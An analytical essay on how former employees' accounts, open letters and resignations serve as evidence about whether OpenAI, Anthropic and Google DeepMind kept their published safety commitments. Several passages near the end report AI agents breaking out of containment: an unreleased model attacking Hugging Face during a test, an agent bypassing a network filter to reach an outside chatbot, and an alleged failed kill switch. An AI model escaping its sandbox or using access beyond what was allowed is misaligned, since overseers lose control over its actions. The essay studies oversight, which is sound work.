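# Former employees and insider disclosures as evidence about AI developers' safety commitments

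## What AI developers promise about safety, and who sees whether they do it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety commitments, which are specific public promises about how they will test those models, protect them from theft and misuse, and decide whether to release them. The most complete commitments are in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level triggers action, and what it will then do. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft,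 Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

AI developers make their safety promises publicly, but most of what they do to keep or break them happens inside the company, so adherence is hard to judge from outside. A developer adheres to a commitment if it did what the version in force at the time required, which is a narrower standard than good conduct.

### What the frameworks contain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses AI capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown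 flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, relies on two recurring documents: a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for safety work, and a series of Risk Reports. It also has rules for publishing, redacting and externally reviewing those reports. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, the power to request such a review and to approve the reviewers.

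Anthropic adopted this design in a contested rewrite earlier in the year. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right. Dates matter because complaining that a company withdrew a promise is different from alleging that it broke the rules in force at the time, though the first complaint may be just as serious.

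Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigation. Google DeepMind (2025) describes risk assessments that end in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, interprets the release rule to mean that an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before broad deployment. A commentary on the new version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of the changes but calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

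### One model from training to release

OpenAI lays out its procedure step by step, which makes it possible to follow a single model through it.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model runs in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and OpenAI regards training without live internet access as the responsible approach. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, staff pick a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) and apply the framework to it.

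OpenAI then evaluates every covered model with automated tests, for which staff have set an indicative score in advance. They test a version that almost never refuses requests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. OpenAI treats even a careful one-time result as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. Slower evaluations can follow, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

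Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group uses this evidence to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for more research. It considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores, so an employee who saw a score above the indicative mark has not necessarily seen a model cross the threshold.

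If the model has crossed a capability threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, request further tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release.

The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board of directors oversees them and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In an update on its voluntary commitments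 for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) also said the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

The Safety Advisory Group dates from the framework's first version, of December 2023, which is summarized in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. An older body, the Deployment Safety Board, brought OpenAI and its investor Microsoft together to review models before release. Some allegations about the GPT-4 period concern its approval. It has no role in the 2025 framework.

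The last step is publication. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category, its reasons for deploying and, if the model is beyond High, information on safeguards. It usually publishes this in a system card, a technical report that accompanies a model. The company may redact or summarise the information to protect safety or its intellectual property.

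| Step | What the public can see | What normally stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Training and containment | Little, unless the company describes it | Which monitoring ran, on which model, from when |
| Evaluations | Scope and selected results in the system card | Full results, problems with the tests, time available |
| Comparison with the threshold | The designation, if the company announces it | The Capabilities Report and any disagreement over it |
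| Safeguards | A summary, for models beyond High | The Safeguards Report and its estimate of remaining risk |
| Safety Advisory Group review | Usually nothing separate | The recommendation and the recorded reasons |
| Sign-off | The release and the stated reasoning | Whether the chief executive followed the advice, and what the board committee asked |
| Publication | The report and its date | What the company left out |

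In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as the first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that threshold, but the September post still linked to the April 2025 version. This is not a clear breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, but an outsider could find the discrepancy by comparing the two documents, without help from anyone inside the company.

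In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no monitoring was running on the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. The public learned this because OpenAI disclosed it, after the incident had already drawn attention. A similar lapse without a break-in might have left outsiders nothing to notice.

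A developer can also omit a step without violating its commitments. The framework applies to a deployment only if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. OpenAI promises outside testing of capabilities only if it judges that a release warrants such testing, and if the testing is available and feasible. An employee who reports that a model was released without a new safeguards review may therefore be describing either a breach or an update that the rules did not cover. According to the November post, OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, wording that does not commit OpenAI to a review.

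### Which promises bind

A framework is a company's own policy. Developers also make commitments in blog posts, to governments and under law, and the consequences of breaking them differ a good deal.

Blog posts often mix promises with hopes. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it believed structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It also called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. If an employee revealed that a run had continued the day after the post without such documents, the disclosure would show a gap between the company's stated belief and its practice, but it would be much less clear whether the company had broken a commitment.

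Commitments to governments are more formal but mostly voluntary. The voluntary ones carry political weight but set no penalty for breaking them. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* records that OpenAI made one set in July 2023 and reported on its progress that October, before the UK AI Safety Summit.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Separate provisions protect some employees who report dangers.

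The law did not make every earlier promise enforceable. For OpenAI, the relevant document is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its framework under the California act and as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and included practices beyond current legal requirements.

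The legal document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It has a far lower threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. Its procedures are looser. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the written justification only "as available and appropriate". An appendix of the Preparedness Framework gives more detail on who decides. Releasing a model whose risk OpenAI itself had judged unacceptable would appear to violate the act. It is less clear whether skipping a Safety Advisory Group meeting would. The promise to halt development at the Critical level and the right of employees to see test summaries appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

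### Who sees what

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or board member with access that the public lacks. That access varies widely, partly by design. OpenAI's security rules for High models limit access by job function and need to know, which protects the models from theft but also limits what any one person can later report.

A researcher normally sees experiments, code and the discussion within a team. Any OpenAI employee may also request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Researchers are therefore well placed to know whether a test took place and how much time it had, but they are unlikely to know what the chief executive read before signing off.

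Safety reviewers (the members of the advisory group and the staff who prepare its reports) see the collected evidence and the reasons for a recommendation, but they may not learn why an executive departed from it. The executive knows the reason and the commercial deadlines, but often sees only someone else's summary of the tests. Board directors are further removed from the tests and depend largely on what management supplies or the board committee demands. However, they can compare what executives told the board with what the documents show, which hardly anyone lower in the company can do.

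Contractors usually see only a small part of the work, such as one set of tests or one stream of training data. OpenAI screens and trains both contractors and employees, but the right to request summaries under the Preparedness Framework belongs to employees.

An insider disclosure is information about a company's internal conduct that an insider gives to the public, the press, a court, a lawmaker or a regulator. Some disclosures are public, such as the 2024 letter from current and former staff of AI companies, while others go to a regulator in confidence. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger, though statutes protect a narrower group. Some whistleblowers report only within the company. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework through an internal channel, and the company promises to investigate and to correct any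 violation it confirms. The framework does not include a promise to publish the result.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks, and had moved senior members to other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and described research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement who all reported to the head of safety. The accounts disagree about whether the team was "disbanded", but they disagree less about the arrangement, since specialists spread across several areas could fit either description. Neither account establishes whether anyone stopped doing a test that the framework requires.

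An outsider who hears that a developer skipped a safety step usually has to judge the claim from a dated promise, a little published evidence, the company's reply and an account from someone who saw part of the process.

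## What an insider's account can and cannot establish

An allegation that a developer broke a safety commitment bundles several claims together, and one insider can usually vouch for only some of them. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A commitment with this wording was in force on this date.
2. This event happened, or a required step did not.
3. The event conflicts with the wording.
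4. No exception stated in the commitment applied.

If all four are true, the developer breached a commitment. An account that fails on one may still describe something important, such as a commitment the developer has weakened or a danger its rules never covered.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted a minor breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and each premise behind the claim of a breach is easy to check. In a review of the policy's first year, the company reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It cited no exception, though it judged the risk minimal and thought the delay had produced better tests. The new version of the policy, in force from 15 October 2024, extended the interval to six months, so the same delay would not have been a breach under the new rule.

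Insiders mostly provide evidence about what happened. Anyone can look up the wording of a policy such as Anthropic's, whose changelog lists nine dated versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The exceptions a policy allows are usually public too, but a company may use one privately. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the required safeguards, but they had to share the plan with the board. An engineer who noticed that a safeguard was missing might not have known about the approval.

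Insiders have no special authority on whether an event conflicts with the wording of a commitment, because that is a question of interpretation. Anthropic disclosed in its 2024 review that it had replaced some placeholder tasks in a test of model autonomy, and that an ambiguous clause might have required it to amend its Responsible Scaling Policy first. This disclosure established the replacement without an insider's account. An insider can still help by reporting how the company understood a clause at the time, particularly because version 2.2 of the policy left unintended ambiguities to the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive.

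### Five kinds of statement

Insiders rarely confine themselves to events. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would confirm or refute it | Bearing on adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed event | "I was still running the test when the model went live." | Test logs, the release time, a colleague who was there | Direct, if the speaker can name the step and the date |
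| Document | A safeguards report dated after the release | Its authenticity, its date, whether it is a draft, the messages around it | Direct for what someone wrote or decided, weaker for what people then did |
| Hearsay | "A colleague told me they skipped the test." | The colleague, or the record the colleague relied on | A lead to follow, worth as much as the colleague's own access |
| Judgement of culture or motive | "Launch dates always beat safety." | A count of launches, delays and overruled objections; staff from other teams | Indirect: it suggests where to look for breaches |
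| Forecast of danger | "The next model could escape our control." | Later events, and until then the quality of the reasoning | Usually none, unless the commitment depends on expected risk |

An insider's forecast can be sincere and well informed without being about whether a company kept its commitments. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he made such a forecast, warning that AI could kill all humans. But some commitments depend on forecasts. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold. If a member of the assessment team had predicted that the model would reach it, that prediction would have been evidence about whether Anthropic had met its own standard.

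A single sentence can also be first-hand on one point and hearsay on another. Oliver Habryka, a critic whom thezvi quotes at length, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. He is a first-hand source for what employees told him, but his account of what Anthropic's leadership had committed to is hearsay from people he does not name. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, answered similar complaints in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He guessed that there was some truth in them but had seen few specifics about who promised what and who had relied on it. Names, dates and saved messages would settle much of that disagreement.

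### Cases that are easy to misclassify

A company can run every test it promised and still cut the time for them, as some OpenAI employees alleged about GPT-4o in 2024. Whether this breaches a commitment depends on whether the wording sets a standard of quality. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one by requiring the company to show that researchers could not draw dangerous help out of a model even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. A rushed team could fall short of that without skipping a test. In its 2024 review, Anthropic counted it as a shortfall that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. An employee's report that testing took a week is therefore a reason to investigate, and it becomes evidence of a breach if the employee can also list what the team left out.

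A promise to evaluate on a fixed schedule can also cause rushed evaluations. Anthropic found that its three-month interval had pushed teams to evaluate often but less thoroughly.

Suppose instead that a developer skips a required review and the model turns out to be harmless. That is still a breach, because none of the four premises is about harm. Anthropic makes the same distinction in promising an annual outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The allegation that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it is also about procedure. A good outcome may make the breach less serious, but the people who skipped the review did not know the outcome at the time.

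An insider's warning may be sincere without describing a breach. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. An employee could call such a model dangerous, and the company could publicly agree and still release it without breaking its policy. They would disagree about whether the release was wise. If the comparison with other developers plays a major role in the decision, however, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. An insider who could show that they had not done so would have evidence of a breach.

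### The promise Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

The hardest case is a promise that a company withdraws before it has to keep it. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling its models or delay deploying them whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting a British government proposal, described the policy as protocols "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

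The text always included an exception. According to GovAI, this began as a narrow clause for an "extreme emergency" and became broader in the second version. By version 2.2, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

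Version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026. The table uses Anthropic's term AI Safety Level (ASL) for a graded set of safeguards.

| | Version 2.2 (from May 2025) | Version 3.0 (from February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic undertaking | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Safeguards that Anthropic plans whatever others do, plus recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone |
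| Duty to pause or delay | Pause training if a new model matches one that needs ASL-3 security and that security is not in place | Delay if Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match |
| Security against state attackers | At least ASL-4 security for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress | An industry-wide recommendation, with company goals that are "not hard commitments" |
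| Changes to the policy | Approved by the board in consultation with the Trust; published before they take effect | Approved in the same way; published before or on the effective date |

For now, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not restore the duty to do so.

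Anthropic said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests and a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The company also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and doubted that one developer could meet the strictest requirements alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

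An insider can report what a company expects. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something close to one.

Critics object that Anthropic encouraged people to rely on the pledge, then dropped it when keeping it was about to become expensive. thezvi reproduces an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, scolded a sceptic for doubting that the policy clearly set out the conditions for a pause. Hubinger has since replied that he was describing the conditions and never claimed that Anthropic would not change them. One commenter on LessWrong answered that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition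 at any time. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for breaking its promise.

The critics have good evidence about what Anthropic led people to expect. The company had used the word "unilaterally", and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The evidence that Anthropic breached its policy is much weaker. Version 2.2 permitted changes and set a procedure for them, so the rewrite conflicts with the policy only if Anthropic departed from that procedure. An insider might know whether the board properly consulted the Trust. The timing also raises a small question, because version 2.2 required publication before a change took effect and Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

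Anthropic could have breached the pause clause itself only by training or deploying a model before 24 February without safeguards that version 2.2 required. Claude Opus 4.6 is one model to examine. On 10 February Anthropic determined that it could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as over this threshold unless it could show otherwise, so an employee who had watched colleagues fail to show this would have valuable evidence. But crossing the threshold would not by itself have forced a pause. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had activated for relevant models in May 2025, and a written case that the company had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

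On the public evidence, the company weakened its commitment in February. Outsiders can establish that by comparing the two versions, and insiders are most useful for explaining why the company made the change when it did.

Anthropic withdrew a smaller commitment even closer to its deadline. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, saying the requirement added needless complexity, and activated ASL-3 safeguards in May. If internal messages showed that staff had expected to miss the deadline, readers would have reason to doubt that explanation, but the change still would not be a breach.

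### Whether judgements of culture are evidence

Many insiders allege that a company rushed or that safety came second, which is broader than alleging that it missed a particular step. One objection is that such judgements are too vague to be evidence. They aren't tied to a date or to a clause in a commitment, two employees may use "rushed" for very different schedules, and a colleague who remembers things differently cannot prove them wrong.

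Staff who have seen many launches can report a pattern that no single document shows. For example, ten borderline test results might each come with a reasonable written argument for treating the model as below the threshold. A reader would find little to object to in any one report, but an employee who sat through all ten decisions would know that borderline results were always decided the same way, and perhaps that managers asked for a second opinion only when the first was inconvenient.

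Karnofsky's post contains a judgement of this kind that is specific enough to test. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He attributes this pressure to the old policy, under which declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. In the same passage, he writes that he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

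If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, it should have been strongest where crossing a threshold was most burdensome. Anthropic's public decisions are loosely consistent with this. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without proof that they were necessary, but those safeguards were manageable. It made the opposite decision on Opus 4.6, though an honest assessment could equally have led to that result. Karnofsky was also arguing for removing the rule he blamed for the pressure, so the claim helped his case. His account is a good reason to check borderline decisions under the old policy, but he does not identify any that were wrong.

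Patterns can also count in a company's favour. Karnofsky recalls many discussions about loosening the filters that block dangerous requests, in which colleagues often objected that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public update. If he is right, the need to report publicly was restraining conduct that outsiders could not see. As with an accusation, supporting this claim would require knowing roughly how many decisions he saw, how often the objection prevailed, and whether colleagues on other teams remember it the same way.

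## Open letters and resignation statements

Open letters and resignation statements are the most public way insiders speak, but they contain mostly judgements and forecasts. Few describe a specific safety step that a company missed. They still show how freely staff could speak, and one critic even named a failing that he had not seen at his company.

### The 2024 letter on the right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, is an open letter of 4 June 2024 from thirteen current and former employees of two AI companies. Six of them withheld their names.

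| Company and status | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

Time likewise counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Of the two from Google DeepMind, only Neel Nanda was a current employee, and he had also worked at Anthropic. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

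Hilton and colleagues argue that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the different risks are. At the time, the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signatories did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily, because the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Without effective government oversight, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable to the public, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower protections helped little because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

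The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
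4. Not to retaliate against current or former staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

The letter does not accuse any company of breaking a particular commitment, and it mentions no model, test or missed review. The signatories did know their own contracts first-hand, and their claim that these agreements barred them from speaking could be checked against a copy. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former employees, which fits the letter's statement that some signatories feared retaliation. They may also have had other reasons, such as keeping on good terms with colleagues. Their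 anonymity makes the letter harder to assess as evidence, because a reader cannot tell whether they worked on safety testing or on something unrelated.

OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee a week earlier, which VentureBeat described as an attempt to address safety concerns on its own terms. Two leaders of its safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had recently left, and Fortune (2025) quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The committee let directors question management, but the signatories had asked for a way for staff to contact the board anonymously.

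Developers have since adopted parts of the four principles, though not necessarily because of the letter. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also ruled out nondisparagement clauses that would keep people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included an internal reporting channel. Neither document promised an anonymous way to report to regulators and an independent organisation, or protection for people who publish confidential information after internal reporting fails. The protections in California's SB 53 apply regardless of what an employer has promised.

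### Resignations before September 2026

In January 2025 Steven Adler, a researcher who had quit OpenAI, made a forecast about the whole industry, warning that AI labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity, as Fortune reported.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until he left on 9 February 2026, so he was well placed to describe the company's conduct. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), his letter to colleagues warned that the world was in peril but did not specify why he was leaving. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Tech Brew (2026) adds that his worries went beyond AI, that he described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, and that he planned to study poetry. By writing "repeatedly seen", Sharma claimed first-hand knowledge, and his role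 means the claim deserves follow-up. But he did not name a decision in which Anthropic had set its values aside, so nobody can compare his account with the policy in force.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week in a New York Times essay over advertising in ChatGPT, and her objection is much easier to test. OpenAI had said that it would label advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. As Tech Brew reports, Hitzig worried that the company's economic incentives would soon lead it to break these pledges, and she compared OpenAI's course with Facebook's. She did not report that OpenAI had already broken them. Any user can check whether the labels are there, but checking whether advertisers influence the answers would probably take careful experiments or inside information.

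In late August, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR. In a later post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he warned that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this".

There is less evidence about other developers. *Entrepreneur* links the February resignations with those of two xAI co-founders, who left within 24 hours of each other, but a departure without a stated complaint is not evidence about safety. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, mentions researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety, but does not name them.

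### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code before other staff refine its behaviour. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, which he joined in 2023. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before his equity there would have vested, but that he still held equity in OpenAI.

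Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first because no rival would behave responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

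In the version of his thread that the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he nonetheless called himself optimistic about coordination. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on the pace of development. He added that preventing a global race might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

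Two current employees quickly supported what Coxon had written about beliefs inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried.

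Hubinger and Marks are first-hand sources for their own beliefs, and their replies make it hard to dismiss Coxon's post as one man's exaggeration. The replies do not show that Anthropic broke a commitment, unless it had promised to have such a plan by then. The fear was also not new. In a 2022 survey Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe.

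Coxon's most useful statement about whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments favours the company. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, also reports that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He had little reason to invent this concession, since it weakened his own case. Still, he could easily have missed a lapse elsewhere in the company during four months of pretraining work.

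Supporters and critics both called him a whistleblower. Hindustan Times reports that he rejects the label because he was saying publicly what AI researchers discuss privately, not revealing company secrets. The word fits him in its broad sense, but his own description better indicates what his post can prove, since the post contains no internal record for anyone to check.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Other critics saw the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. They can cite a Hindustan Times report that Coxon, who said he decided alone to leave the industry, then sought advice from friends and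 members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified his statements. Their help may partly explain how the post passed 115 million views, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic's staff believe what he says they believe.

### David Robinson's essay on OpenAI

David Robinson had worked much more closely on the safety commitments. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

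Some of Robinson's essay is observation, including his description of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's own term for releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. OpenAI does not hide this practice, so the dispute is over whether it is still acceptable. Robinson also writes that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". Twelve launches in three and a half years is an average of one every three and a half months, which is fast, but it does not show whether anyone ran out of time for a test.

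Robinson also cited incidents, and published reports support the most serious one, the unmonitored attack on Hugging Face in July. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson also mentioned a more recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. This case is harder to match with a published account. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent had bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, and that the company had then stopped the run. If Robinson meant this incident, OpenAI's report is evidence that the agent escaped, but a record of the shutdown attempt would be needed to determine whether the switch failed.

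His main conclusions are judgements. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that an environment where such incidents can happen is "no place to grow artificial minds". He wanted companies to rely more on safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and wanted new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. He did not accuse his colleagues of bad faith. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling them smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

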